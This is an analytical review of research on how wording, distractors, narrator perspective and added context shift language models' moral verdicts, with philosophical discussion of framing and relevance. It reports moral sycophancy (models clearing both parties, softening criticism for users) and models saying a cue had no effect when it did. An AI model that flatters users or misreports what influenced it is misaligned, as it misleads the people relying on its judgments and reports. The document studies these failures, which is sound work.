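Some cues clearly backfired here. In the main task, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the cue, as did 75% of those for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78% of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference, so asking a model whether a framing affected it is a poor way to find out. Reasoning made the models less sensitive to emotional appeals and to the user's stated preference, but much more sensitive to the worked examples.

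### Do flips concentrate in ambiguous cases?

Some posts are harder to judge than others. To find out whether these are the ones that flip, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of the original posts to each model 15 times and calculated the *normalised entropy* of the answers:

$$\mathrm{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers that gave verdict $k$. The score is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. If ten answers give one verdict and five give another, the score is about 0.4.

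Verdicts flipped more often on posts with higher uncertainty scores. The fitted flip rate was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, at a score of 0.05, where the model is nearly certain, and 35% to 55% at a score of 0.4. The researchers conclude that edits change the verdict in cases that were already ambiguous.

However, much of this rise is noise. The analysis compared the verdict on the edited post with a single run on the original. If a model splits ten to five, two runs on the *identical* post will differ with probability 2 × ⅔ × ⅓, or 44%, which is in the middle of the range for ambiguous posts. At a score of 0.05, chance explains only about 3%. An edit that reversed the split from ten-to-five to five-to-ten would raise the expected flip rate only from 44% to 56%. Flip rates are therefore a poor measure of how strongly an edit affects the verdict in an ambiguous case, and one would need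 to compare the probabilities themselves.

How often a verdict flips also depends on the original verdict. Verdicts that blame the other party are the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. Those that blame no one are the least stable, although the paper gives their flip rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. More than half of all flips (58%) changed whether the narrator bore any blame.

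### Instructions, free replies and reasoning

The same researchers also changed the instructions while keeping the text the same, for 1,200 texts that included 100 original posts. On the original posts, asking for the explanation first and then the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5%, ranging from 11% for Claude to 39% for GPT-4.1. The system-prompt version also shortened the definitions of the five verdicts, so the move alone may not explain all of those flips.

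van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the instructions matter more than anything in the story. That comparison is unfair to the instructions, because the two samples differ. For the 100 posts the researchers chose 25 for each of four verdicts, so only a quarter had the most stable one, blaming the other party. In the full set that verdict made up 55.6%. A sample with more fragile verdicts will produce more flips whatever one changes.

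The largest change came from removing the instructions, so that the model saw only the post. A second language model then sorted the free replies into the five verdicts, and 55% differed from the original ones. This figure is unreliable because human raters agreed with the classifier on only about half of the replies they checked. They agreed much better on whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. By that measure, removing the instructions moved 775 verdicts from blaming the narrator to clearing them and only 100 the other way. Huang found that free replies matched the other formats well, but had told the models to decide on one course of action. Without instructions, the models here mostly offered support and practical advice.

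Reasoning before answering made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions for 67.8% of texts without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. The figures were 58.6% for DeepSeek V3 and 61.3% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. The researchers also analysed 9,831 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, for signs that the model had rechecked its conclusion. Verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time where models rechecked under all three sets of instructions, compared with 76.2% where they never rechecked. Rechecking may not be the cause, since hard cases can lead to both rechecking and inconsistent verdicts. Much of the rechecking was also superficial. It looked capable of changing the answer in half of Claude's traces but in only 14% of those from QwQ-32B, which often wrote "but wait" and then repeated the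 same alternatives. QwQ-32B was also the least stable of the four reasoning models tested.

### When both parties tell the story

The swing towards the narrator in free replies looks like *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with the view or interests of the user. One can test for this by letting each party to the same quarrel tell it. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, took 1,591 Reddit posts in which readers had sided with the narrator, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's side. The tested model could answer only "YTA" or "NTA" ("Not the Asshole"). The pair is unusual because a consistent model has to change its answer: if the first narrator is in the right, the second is in the wrong. The score for *moral sycophancy* is the share of pairs in which the model clears both narrators:

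$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, b_i$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs, $a_i$ is 1 if the model clears the original narrator of pair $i$ and 0 if not, and $b_i$ is the same for the other party.

In one version of a paired story, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing" in an argument about birth control. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o cleared both, while Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the mother. The average score across eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 48%.

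A model can score high without siding with the user. A model that ignored the story and answered "NTA" at random 69% of the time would clear both narrators in 48% of pairs (0.69 × 0.69). Such a model is lenient or biased toward one label, but its verdicts don't depend on who tells the story. Counting the pairs in which a model *blames* both narrators would help to distinguish leniency or label bias from siding with the user, just as Cheung and colleagues compared double yeses with double noes.

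The retelling can also change the case. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reproduces a pair from the benchmark in which a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, it was a "much-needed night with my coworkers". A sensible reader could think it was fine for the teenager to be annoyed and for the mother to go out, and so clear both. The 48% therefore mixes siding with the user, general leniency and reasonable responses to two different accounts.

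Klem and Peters repeated the test on 1,000 of the pairs with four models from 2026, using both the programming interface that researchers normally use and the chat websites that the public uses. DeepSeek V4 Flash cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but only 43% on the website, with reasoning switched off in both. In general, however, the models were more sycophantic on the websites, especially in validating the user or softening criticism. The instructions and filters that companies add to their chat websites may cause these differences, but the study does not isolate their effect. A score for "DeepSeek" may therefore describe a service that few members of the public use. A smaller project by Wang (2026), *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found reduced moral sycophancy in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

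Sycophancy does not explain the flips in the third-person retellings, though. If models had been protecting the narrator because the narrator was the user, changing "I" to "the main person" should have led them to blame that person more. Instead, they blamed the narrator alone less often. They also blamed the other party alone less often, and more often blamed everyone or no one.

### Unrelated text before the case

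*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* tests the effect of text unrelated to the dilemma, whereas every edit so far has changed the account of the quarrel itself. The researchers took short narratives that people had rated as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, and rewrote them in the second person. In an unpleasant one, you are waiting at a railway station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. In a pleasant one, you eat breakfast over the newspaper on a Saturday morning. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties. The narrative came first, then the word "Later", then a dilemma from MoralChoice and the instruction to answer A or B.

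The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the action that follows a moral rule, in scenarios where one action is clearly better.

| Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |

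The paper's headline result is that distractors can shift moral judgments by over 30%. In this table, that figure corresponds to Llama's fall from 96.2% to 66.5%, which is 29.7 percentage points, or 31% of the starting value. Llama is a very small model, and neutral added text also lowered its score by about 20 points, so only about nine points can be due to the text being unpleasant. Qwen shows a clearer emotional effect, since only the unpleasant text lowered its score. The score of GPT-4.1, the one large model, moved by one point.

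A further experiment used 250 Reddit posts and placed the narrative before the instructions. Qwen's probability of clearing the narrator rose from 46.6% to 78.9% after an unpleasant narrative, but also to 72.8% after a neutral one and 74.8% after a pleasant one. Again, most of the shift came from the presence of extra text, whatever its tone. GPT-4.1 moved by less than three points. On the two small models that could process pictures, unrelated pictures had a similar effect to text, but a weaker one.

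Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context reduced Qwen's loss from 11.9 points to 1.8 but did not help Llama. Reasoning also helped Qwen. On 50 scenarios with an unpleasant narrative, it lost 7.4 points without reasoning and 1.2 with it. Some of its reasoning traces still linked the narrative to the dilemma through what a person in a bad mood would be *likely* to do.

### Why the listed considerations can stay the same

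*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) used the same narratives and reached a more optimistic conclusion. Its benchmark, MORPH-1K, asks models to list all the morally relevant features of each of 1,000 short stories written by GPT-5.4, rather than to give a verdict. In one story, Anika's family meets every New Year to divide up the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, because the ritual tends to leave the unpaid work to the same women, but her father says the tradition holds the family together. The researchers added a distractor narrative, an unrelated earlier chat, or details such as a ticking clock and creaking chairs, and compared the lists with and without the addition.

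Two lists can make the same points in different words, so the comparison needs a measure of meaning. An *embedding model* turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, here 4,096 of them, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One can treat the numbers as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The *cosine similarity* of two arrows depends only on the angle between them: it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each feature in list $A$, the researchers found the most similar feature in list $B$, and then averaged:

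$$\mathrm{sim}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\ \max_{b \in B}\ \cos(a, b)$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of features in $A$. They calculated the average in both directions. The clean-to-distracted average falls if the clean list has a point that the distracted list lacks, and the distracted-to-clean average falls if the distraction introduces a new point.

A score of 0.85 is hard to interpret by itself, because any two lists of moral considerations have something in common, and a model that gave every story the same stock list would also score highly. Kilov and colleagues therefore compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated stories. The average similarity, the model's *floor*, ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. With distractions, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, at least 0.16 above their floors. To check that the measure could detect failure, they also tested a tiny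 model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which scored at or below the floor in several conditions.

The floor is easy to beat because it only rules out lists as different as those for two unrelated stories. Suppose a list has ten points, each matched at 0.87, and the distraction makes the model drop one of them, whose best remaining match is 0.60. The average falls only to 0.84, even if the missing point was that the women do all the work. The comparison also needs a ceiling, which would be the similarity between two sets of lists for the same undistracted story. Without it, nobody can tell whether 0.85 is as good as a repeat would give or reflects a real loss. In most conditions, the distractions also changed the number of features listed. The researchers think this mainly reflects how finely a model divides its points, but they accept that some changes could be moral changes that the measure missed.

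Kilov and colleagues present their result as contrary to the distractor study, but the two experiments differ in almost everything except the narratives. Three of the four models in the earlier study have three or four billion parameters and answered without reasoning. The later study used large models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at high reasoning effort. The earlier study's effects are also small in the conditions closest to these, with GPT-4.1 or with Qwen allowed to reason. The prompts differ too. In the earlier study "you" meet the drunk man and "later" have to choose, so the text presents both events as parts of one person's day. In MORPH-1K the narrative is about "you", but the question is about "the following story", which is about Anika, so the wording marks where the case begins.

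Both results could be true even with the same models and prompts, because a list of considerations doesn't show how much weight each one gets. Anika's case has the same features whether the model tells her to keep the ritual or to hire the agency, so a distraction could change the advice without changing the list. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* has some evidence of this. For the Reddit posts, its researchers used a classifier to score how far each explanation appealed to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The average scores typically moved by less than 2% whichever narrative came first, even though Qwen's verdicts had moved by about 30 points. However, averages over five broad values could hide changes in individual explanations. A better test would ask one model for both a verdict and a list on the same cases, and repeat the runs to measure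 how much each varies by chance.

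## Which differences between two versions of a case should change the verdict?

Anyone who counts a changed verdict as an error has judged that nothing relevant changed between the two versions. Debiasing depends on the same judgment, because a model trained to ignore tone may also ignore it in cases where tone matters. Researchers disagree about which differences are relevant. Sauter and Schirmer treat emotional salience as morally relevant, and wrote test cases to see how far a vivid account of suffering moves the verdict. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, list emotional valence among the distractors that a sound model should ignore, along with small talk and the user's identity.

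### Three groups of differences

| Difference | Example | Should it affect the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | "Lie" is option A or option B | No |
| Print order | "Yes or no" or "no or yes" | No |
| Lives at stake | The trolley threatens five people or one | Yes |
| Promise | You did or did not promise to keep the secret | Yes |
| Consent | The patient did or did not agree to the operation | Yes |
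| Acting or allowing | You push someone into a river or fail to pull them out | Disputed |
| Kinship | The person in need is a stranger or your sister | Disputed |
| Vivid description | "She is in pain" or a paragraph about her screams | Disputed |
| Urgency | You must decide now or by next week | Disputed |
| Narrator | The mother or the daughter describes the quarrel | Disputed |

Option letters are irrelevant because a researcher could assign them by tossing a coin without changing the story. Differences in lives, promises and consent are relevant because nearly every moral theory gives these some weight, though theories disagree about how much. A relevant difference need not flip the verdict. For example, a promise may make keeping a secret somewhat more important but still be outweighed by a stronger reason for telling.

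Some of the disagreement about the last five rows comes from mixing up a fact with the way someone tells it. Urgency can be a fact: if the decision cannot wait, there may be no time to ask permission, and that removes an option. A user who writes "I need an answer NOW" about a decision due next week has only added pressure. Vivid description is similar. A paragraph about screams may tell the reader that the pain is severe, which matters. If both versions already state how severe it is, the extra detail should not count for much, since otherwise a victim with an eloquent narrator would have a stronger claim than one who suffers just as badly. (The two research teams also mean different things by emotion. Sauter and Schirmer added phrases such as "terrified screams", whereas Tennant and colleagues printed a new consideration in capital letters.)

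Whether kinship should change the verdict is disputed, even when the facts are stated carefully. In an example from Sauter and Schirmer, a law-abiding citizen who would not smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger might do it for their own child. Many people think the relationship itself is a reason to treat the cases differently, because parents have special duties to their children. A strict impartialist would reply that the stranger's child is just as ill. Sauter and Schirmer use the language of both views, calling kinship morally relevant but also describing tolerance of rule-breaking for close others as a "partiality bias". The right verdict depends largely on the role of the person deciding, since a parent may favour their own child but a judge or a hospital administrator should not.

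### When the choice of words is evidence

Suppose someone who lent a friend money asks whether it would be unkind to demand the rest now. "He has paid back half" and "He still owes half" describe the same debt, but the choice of wording may still be relevant to the verdict, because a lender is probably more likely to write the first sentence when the repayments are going well. A reader who judges the friend more gently after reading it may have drawn a sensible inference.

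Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, object to the usual reading of framing experiments. They argue that a framing effect shows irrationality only when the two descriptions are *information equivalent*, meaning that the speaker's choice between them tells the listener nothing that bears on the decision. Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, so that each must be true whenever the other is, without meeting this condition.

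The proof, which Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give in outline, takes one step of probability theory. Let $C$ be some background fact, such as that a new treatment works better than the usual one, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two descriptions a doctor might choose. Bayes' rule gives the odds of $C$ after hearing $A$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\text{not } C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

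If doctors choose $A$ more often when $C$ is true, the first fraction on the right is above 1, so hearing $A$ makes $C$ more probable and hearing $B$ makes it less probable. Suppose doctors quote the survival rate 80% of the time when a treatment is better than usual and 40% of the time when it is not, and the two situations are equally common. A patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at 67%, while one who hears the equivalent mortality rate should put it at 25%.

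*When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments suggesting that speakers do choose their words in this way. In one, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until both held the same amount, then were asked to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had been full. In another, participants described a research team's record to a manager. They were more likely to count its successes if they had read that the team was impressive, and its failures if they had read that it was weak.

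Listeners seem to use this information. People thought more highly of a basketball player described by shots made instead of shots missed. The effect was much smaller among those who knew the sport, presumably because they had less need to guess what a normal record looks like. The same experts showed the usual framing effect on a medical question. In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) also treat framing effects as a sensible response to messages that convey different information.

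In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the case. Participants usually cannot tell this, and neither can a language model reading an edited post that looks like any other user's message. Some verdict changes in the laboratory may therefore come from treating wording as evidence, a habit that works well in ordinary conversation.

This defence requires evidence that speakers prefer a particular wording in particular circumstances, and that those circumstances justify the listener's reaction. McKenzie and colleagues accept that nobody has shown this for the disease problem, where both programmes are worded in the same way and it is unclear why describing outcomes as lives saved should favour the programme with the guaranteed outcome. It is even less clear what a user could convey by labelling an option "(B)" instead of "Case 2".

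The defence also assumes that the speaker is trying to be helpful. Leong and McKenzie (2018) varied whether speakers and listeners had the same interests. When their interests diverged, speakers no longer chose their wording consistently and listeners no longer drew systematic inferences from it. Someone who describes their own quarrel and asks who was at fault has an obvious interest in the answer, so a sensible reader discounts the slant. The narrator's identity may still be evidence about what the account leaves out, which is a reason to be less confident in any verdict but not to favour or punish the narrator. If the mother's and daughter's accounts contain the same facts, the verdict on who was at fault should stay the same, although advice on what to do next will differ because they have different options.

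### When neither answer is wrong

The standard objection to framing effects assumes that one option is better, so a person who chooses differently under two descriptions must have chosen badly under one of them. McKenzie and colleagues point out that this requires *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If a person is exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to one option should tip the choice, but in real dilemmas it doesn't. In Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother, a slightly better train connection to the front would not settle the matter.

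A small calculation shows how such gaps arise. Suppose two options are scored on two values, and someone thinks the first value matters two to three times as much as the second but has no more exact view. An option scoring 5 on both values beats one scoring 4 and 6, because a point on the first value is worth at least two on the second. Whether it beats an option scoring 4 and 7.5 is undetermined, because that depends on whether the weight is above or below 2.5. If the wording tips this second choice, either result is consistent with the person's values.

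This is compatible with Demaree-Cotton's argument that someone who would call an act wrong under one description and not wrong under an equivalent one must be mistaken in one of the two cases. The two positions are about different kinds of answer. "Turning the trolley is wrong" and "turning the trolley is not wrong" contradict each other, so at least one is false, but "I would choose A" and "I would choose B" don't contradict each other if neither option is better. A flip between "the narrator is at fault" and "the narrator is not at fault" is therefore stronger evidence of error than a flip between A and B in a close dilemma. Still, a service that gives two people opposite advice because they phrased the question differently may be treating them unfairly, even when both pieces of advice are defensible.

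The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects as rational even when people know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing. He argues against the principle of *extensionality*, on which the value someone places on an outcome should not depend on how it is described. In one of his examples, the Greek commander Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter to get a wind for his fleet. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez considers these preferences rational because each description brings out reasons that the other hides, and someone who takes a complicated situation seriously ought to respond to both.

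Critics think a simpler account fits the example. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) treats such preferences as holding only "other things equal", so Agamemnon can value both obedience to the gods and his daughter's life without ranking the same outcome in two places. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, similarly object that Bermúdez confuses preferences over outcomes with preferences over aspects of outcomes. The criticism seems right about the logic, but it doesn't undermine Bermúdez's practical advice to look at a hard case under more than one description before deciding.

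That advice does not justify the changes of verdict in most tests of language models, because Agamemnon has both descriptions in mind, whereas a model questioned in two fresh sessions sees one description each time and may never consider the other. Bermúdez's argument supports having a model raise both descriptions within a single answer.

Asking people which differences matter would not produce an agreed list of irrelevant ones. Kahneman and Tversky once proposed that the decision maker, after due reflection, should judge whether two problems differ enough to justify different choices, and they believed that people want to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues found otherwise. About a fifth of the participants they analysed answered the two versions of a disease problem differently. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), these participants rated doing so at 1.3 on average,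 against 0.1 among the rest. Reading arguments for and against consistency had almost no effect on the ratings. The higher rating is only weak evidence that answering differently is reasonable, because people who have just done so have a motive to call it reasonable.

### Doing, allowing and saying "no"

Many philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Philippa Foot imagined a driver rushing to save five people. It seems permissible for the driver to leave one other person to die on the way, but not to run over someone trapped on the road, although in both cases one person dies and five live. Frances Kamm's proposed explanation is that someone we let die loses only life they would have had with our help, whereas someone we kill loses life they would have had without it.

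James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die with a pair of cases. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, finds that the child has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems as bad as the first, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. Kamm and others reply that a difference can matter in some settings without affecting our judgment of every pair of cases, and that the men's motives here are so vile that we notice nothing else.

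If the distinction between killing and letting die is sound, some of the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues measured in language models may be a moral view that many thoughtful people share. Debiasing models until they are indifferent between the two would mean taking a side in the dispute over that distinction.

However, the distinction between doing and allowing cannot justify answering "no" whichever way a question is worded. In the choice between staying on a call and leaving it to help a roommate, someone who thinks it better not to intervene has a view about whether to help, so they would say "no" to "Should I leave?" but not to "Should I stay?" A model that says "no" to both questions has rejected both options, which no position on doing and allowing implies.

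The doctrine also concerns harm, so it does not imply that inaction is better when acting would hurt nobody. It therefore gives little support to a preference for inaction that persists where acting breaks no moral rule. An evaluator can average out the effect of wording, as Huang did, and then compare cases in which acting causes the harm with cases in which inaction permits it. Any asymmetry that remains might be a moral view, and removing it would need a moral argument.

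### Can intuitions settle the disputed cases?

Foot, Kamm and Rachels all rely on intuitions about cases, and framing can affect intuitions. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong bases an argument on this fact, and Demaree-Cotton sets out its steps. If people ought to know that they formed their moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, then the intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable, they occur in many circumstances, and people ought to know that they do. So in those circumstances nobody is justified in relying on a moral intuition alone.

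Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but objects to the second. We sometimes see things wrongly too, yet hardly anyone concludes that sight never justifies a belief. Whether a belief is justified depends on how likely it is that the frame determined it, and Sinnott-Armstrong assumed that this probability was large without estimating it.

An experiment by Haidt and Baron, which Demaree-Cotton uses, bears directly on whether relationships matter. Nick is selling a car that he knows has a one-in-three chance of breaking down within 10,000 miles. He lies about this to the buyer, Kathy, who is a stranger in one version, an acquaintance in another and a friend in a third. Among participants who read the stranger version first, 88% rated the lie as worse when Kathy was a friend, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined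 a given participant's judgment. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own examples of unreliable processes have error rates of 45% or 50%.

The 22% is a minimum, because comparisons between groups miss switches that cancel out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) made a related criticism of such comparisons in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and gave the different versions to the same people instead. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if framing rarely reverses an intuition, it can make the intuition stronger or weaker, and philosophers often rely on strength when two intuitions conflict.

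When the difference between two versions of a case is morally irrelevant, a judgment that flips between them is wrong in only one version. If judgments flip on 30% of pairs with irrelevant differences, at least 15% of all the answers are wrong. The share may be higher, since answers that don't flip may also be wrong. This holds for models as well as people, provided that the answers are claims about right and wrong and not mere choices.

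Intuitions about which considerations count may be more stable than verdicts about what to do. Someone can be unsure whether to turn the trolley and still be sure that the death of the one person counts against it. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses an earlier study that found no effect of framing on judgments of this kind. But in one of the experiments, about a quarter of participants did not agree that causing an innocent person's death counted against an action. Even if people agreed about which considerations count, they could still disagree about how much each one weighs, and most disputed cases depend on those weights.

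Intuitions can help us decide which differences should change the verdict, but one reaction to one wording is not enough. In the car story, a majority in each group thought that lying to a friend was worse, which is better evidence that friendship matters than either group's result alone.

### Why a fixed list of features to ignore goes wrong

Even if researchers agreed on a list of differences that should change the verdict, Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* implies that the list would fail in some cases. Dancy holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole it from the library. The pleasure an act gives usually counts in its favour, but the pleasure a torturer takes in his work makes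 the torture worse. Dancy concludes that morality doesn't depend on general principles, and that a competent judge has to see what matters in each case.

Generalists reply that the principles were stated too loosely. Perhaps the principle is to return property to its rightful owner, which explains both the ordinary loan and the stolen book. A principle can also include its own conditions, for example that a promise counts if the person gave it freely and it does not require a serious wrong. Dancy answers that nobody can complete the list of conditions in advance. Generalists can accept this and still say that incomplete principles are useful guides, and that without any principles it would be hard to teach morality or predict what another person will do.

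The two sides have nearly the same implication for debiasing. Whether relevance varies from case to case or follows principles with many conditions, a short list of words or topics to ignore will exclude details that matter in some cases. "The weather was warm for the season" is irrelevant to a quarrel about a wedding invitation, but it could decide the verdict if the narrator left a dog in a parked car. A narrator's height and weight are usually irrelevant, but they matter in the Reddit post about body image. Gender is no reason to save one pedestrian over another, but it may be central to a complaint about unequal pay.

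Option letters can safely be treated as irrelevant to the verdict because they belong to the answer format, not the case. Print order can be treated the same way only when software has shuffled the options, since a user who writes out two options may put their favourite first. For any change inside the story, someone has to compare the two versions and judge whether the change matters in that case. A method that removes a model's sensitivity to a whole category, such as emotion or family, will remove some correct responses along with the faulty ones.

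### New facts can overturn a sound verdict

Good reasoning sometimes requires a verdict to change. Tennant and colleagues give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and ought to keep the promise. On the way, the person learns that their child has had a medical emergency, and now they ought to break the promise. The first verdict was right given what the person knew at the time.

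Reasoning of this kind is *defeasible*: a conclusion can be well supported and still give way to further information. Mathematical proof works differently. If a set of premises $\Gamma$ proves a conclusion $Q$, it still proves $Q$ after one adds any further premise $p$:

$$\text{if } \Gamma \vdash Q, \text{ then } \Gamma \cup \{p\} \vdash Q$$

Moral reasoning lacks what logicians call *monotonicity*, the property that adding facts never overturns a conclusion. The promise supports going to the café, but the promise together with the emergency does not. The verdict reverses again if a second call reveals that the hospital had mixed up two children.

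A defeasible reasoner can therefore change its verdict repeatedly and still be consistent, as long as the same total set of facts always leads to the same verdict. Tennant and colleagues add that the order in which the facts arrive shouldn't matter, and compare a model that violates this to one that gets 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3.

The comparison with arithmetic is less exact in a live conversation. Tennant and colleagues note that a user who brings up certain considerations later may be trying to persuade the model, so the order can be a clue to what the user wants to hear. The order is seldom evidence about the merits of the case.

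Their experiment includes both irrelevant and relevant additions. In the irrelevant one, the user talks about the weather. In the relevant one, a second model invents a new constraint that counts against the tested model's advice. For instance, if the model had recommended exposing a holiday resort's unethical practices, the user might object that they have no internet connection and leave in two hours. A robust model should ignore the weather and take account of the constraint. But a model that gave in to any objection would also pass both tests, because small talk is not an objection. Adding an objection with no merit would distinguish such a model from one that responds to reasons.

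### How sensitive to context should a model be?

Sauter and Schirmer describe three positions on this and find fault with each. One is that a model should decline to answer moral dilemmas, which avoids spreading its biases or telling people how to live. They consider this insufficient because users can get around refusals with creative prompting, and a model that helps people make decisions will be asked moral questions whether or not anyone labels them as such. Refusal is also not neutral for someone who has to act soon.

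The second position holds that a model should apply fixed moral rules consistently, however the user presents the situation. This appeals to institutions that owe everyone equal treatment. Sauter and Schirmer worry about "contextual blindness", in which a model becomes so consistent that it misses the difference between a routine action and an urgent necessity. Asking the user clarifying questions would help with missing facts but would not determine whose values the model should apply. An institution could supply its own written policy, but Sauter and Schirmer think it is unrealistic to expect individual users to spell out a complete moral outlook before asking for advice.

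The principle that identical cases should be treated identically is uncontroversial, but applying it requires deciding which cases are identical. Someone who wants a model to give the same verdict "regardless of framing" must still decide whether replacing "a stranger" with "your daughter" changes only the framing or also the facts of the case.

The third position is that a model should weigh context as people do. This would make its advice more familiar and probably more useful, but people disagree about how much family or suffering should count, and they are prone to the framing effects that debiasing is meant to remove. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human judgment as the ideal, partly because people favour their own group. They also hypothesise that current models imitate human sensitivity by reacting to striking words without grasping why the context matters, which would leave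 the models open to manipulation.

Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need to mute its sensitivity to context, while a personal assistant might need more sensitivity to relationships or emotion. This is reasonable for kinship, because the right degree of partiality depends on the role. But it would be a poor reason to let a personal assistant's advice depend on which option came first.

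## Do models respond to stakes, relationships and new facts when they should?

Early research suggested that language models applied moral rules too rigidly. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) studied cases that call for an exception to a rule, and Sauter and Schirmer cite it for the finding that models failed to apply rules flexibly in new contexts. Newer models clearly change their verdicts when the context changes, but it is harder to establish that they do so for good reasons.

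### Adding a reason to break a rule

Sauter and Schirmer built a dataset called *Contextual MoralChoice* to measure how much context changes a moral verdict. They took the high-ambiguity dilemmas from MoralChoice and kept those in which annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. GPT-4o then generated up to three variations of each dilemma, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The finished set has 302 dilemmas, with 269 variations that spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, 138 that describe suffering vividly and 178 that replace a stranger with someone close.

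In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The first variation adds that killing him "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The second adds a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams". In the third, the hostages are "your family". The researchers meant the first kind of variation to make existing benefits more explicit without changing the outcomes. But preventing further crimes is a new benefit, so this kind of variation also raises the stakes.

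To measure the effect, they used the marginal action likelihood, which averages a model's answers over several question forms. The *contextual preference shift* is the change in this average for the action that breaks the rule:

$$\mathrm{CPS}(x) = p(a^\star \mid \mathcal{Z}(v(x))) - p(a^\star \mid \mathcal{Z}(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original dilemma, $v(x)$ is the variation, and $a^\star$ is the action that breaks the rule. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 18 of 60 answers to the original and in 24 of 60 when the hostages are family, the shift is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

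Nearly all of the 22 models shifted towards breaking the rule, most of them by 5 to 15 points on average. Spelling out the consequences moved GPT-5.1 by 5.3 points and the much smaller Qwen3 8B by 17.5. When the researchers let these two models reason before answering, Qwen's shift fell to 11.6 points, but the other shifts hardly changed.

Near-ties don't explain all of the reversals. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 were rarely near 50% on the original dilemmas, but they often reversed their verdicts when the text added consequences or emotion.

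Sauter and Schirmer had no irrelevant variations for comparison, which is the study's main weakness and one they acknowledge. Every variation also favours breaking the rule, so a model that became more willing to break rules after *any* change to the text would look responsive. Two results reduce this concern a little. Random disturbance would pull answers towards 50%, which could look like a shift towards rule-breaking in a model that usually follows the rules. But the Meta and DeepSeek models already broke the rule about 47% of the time on average, and they still moved by 4 to 10 points. Extra length cannot explain the effect of relationships, because those variations were only about one word longer than the originals.

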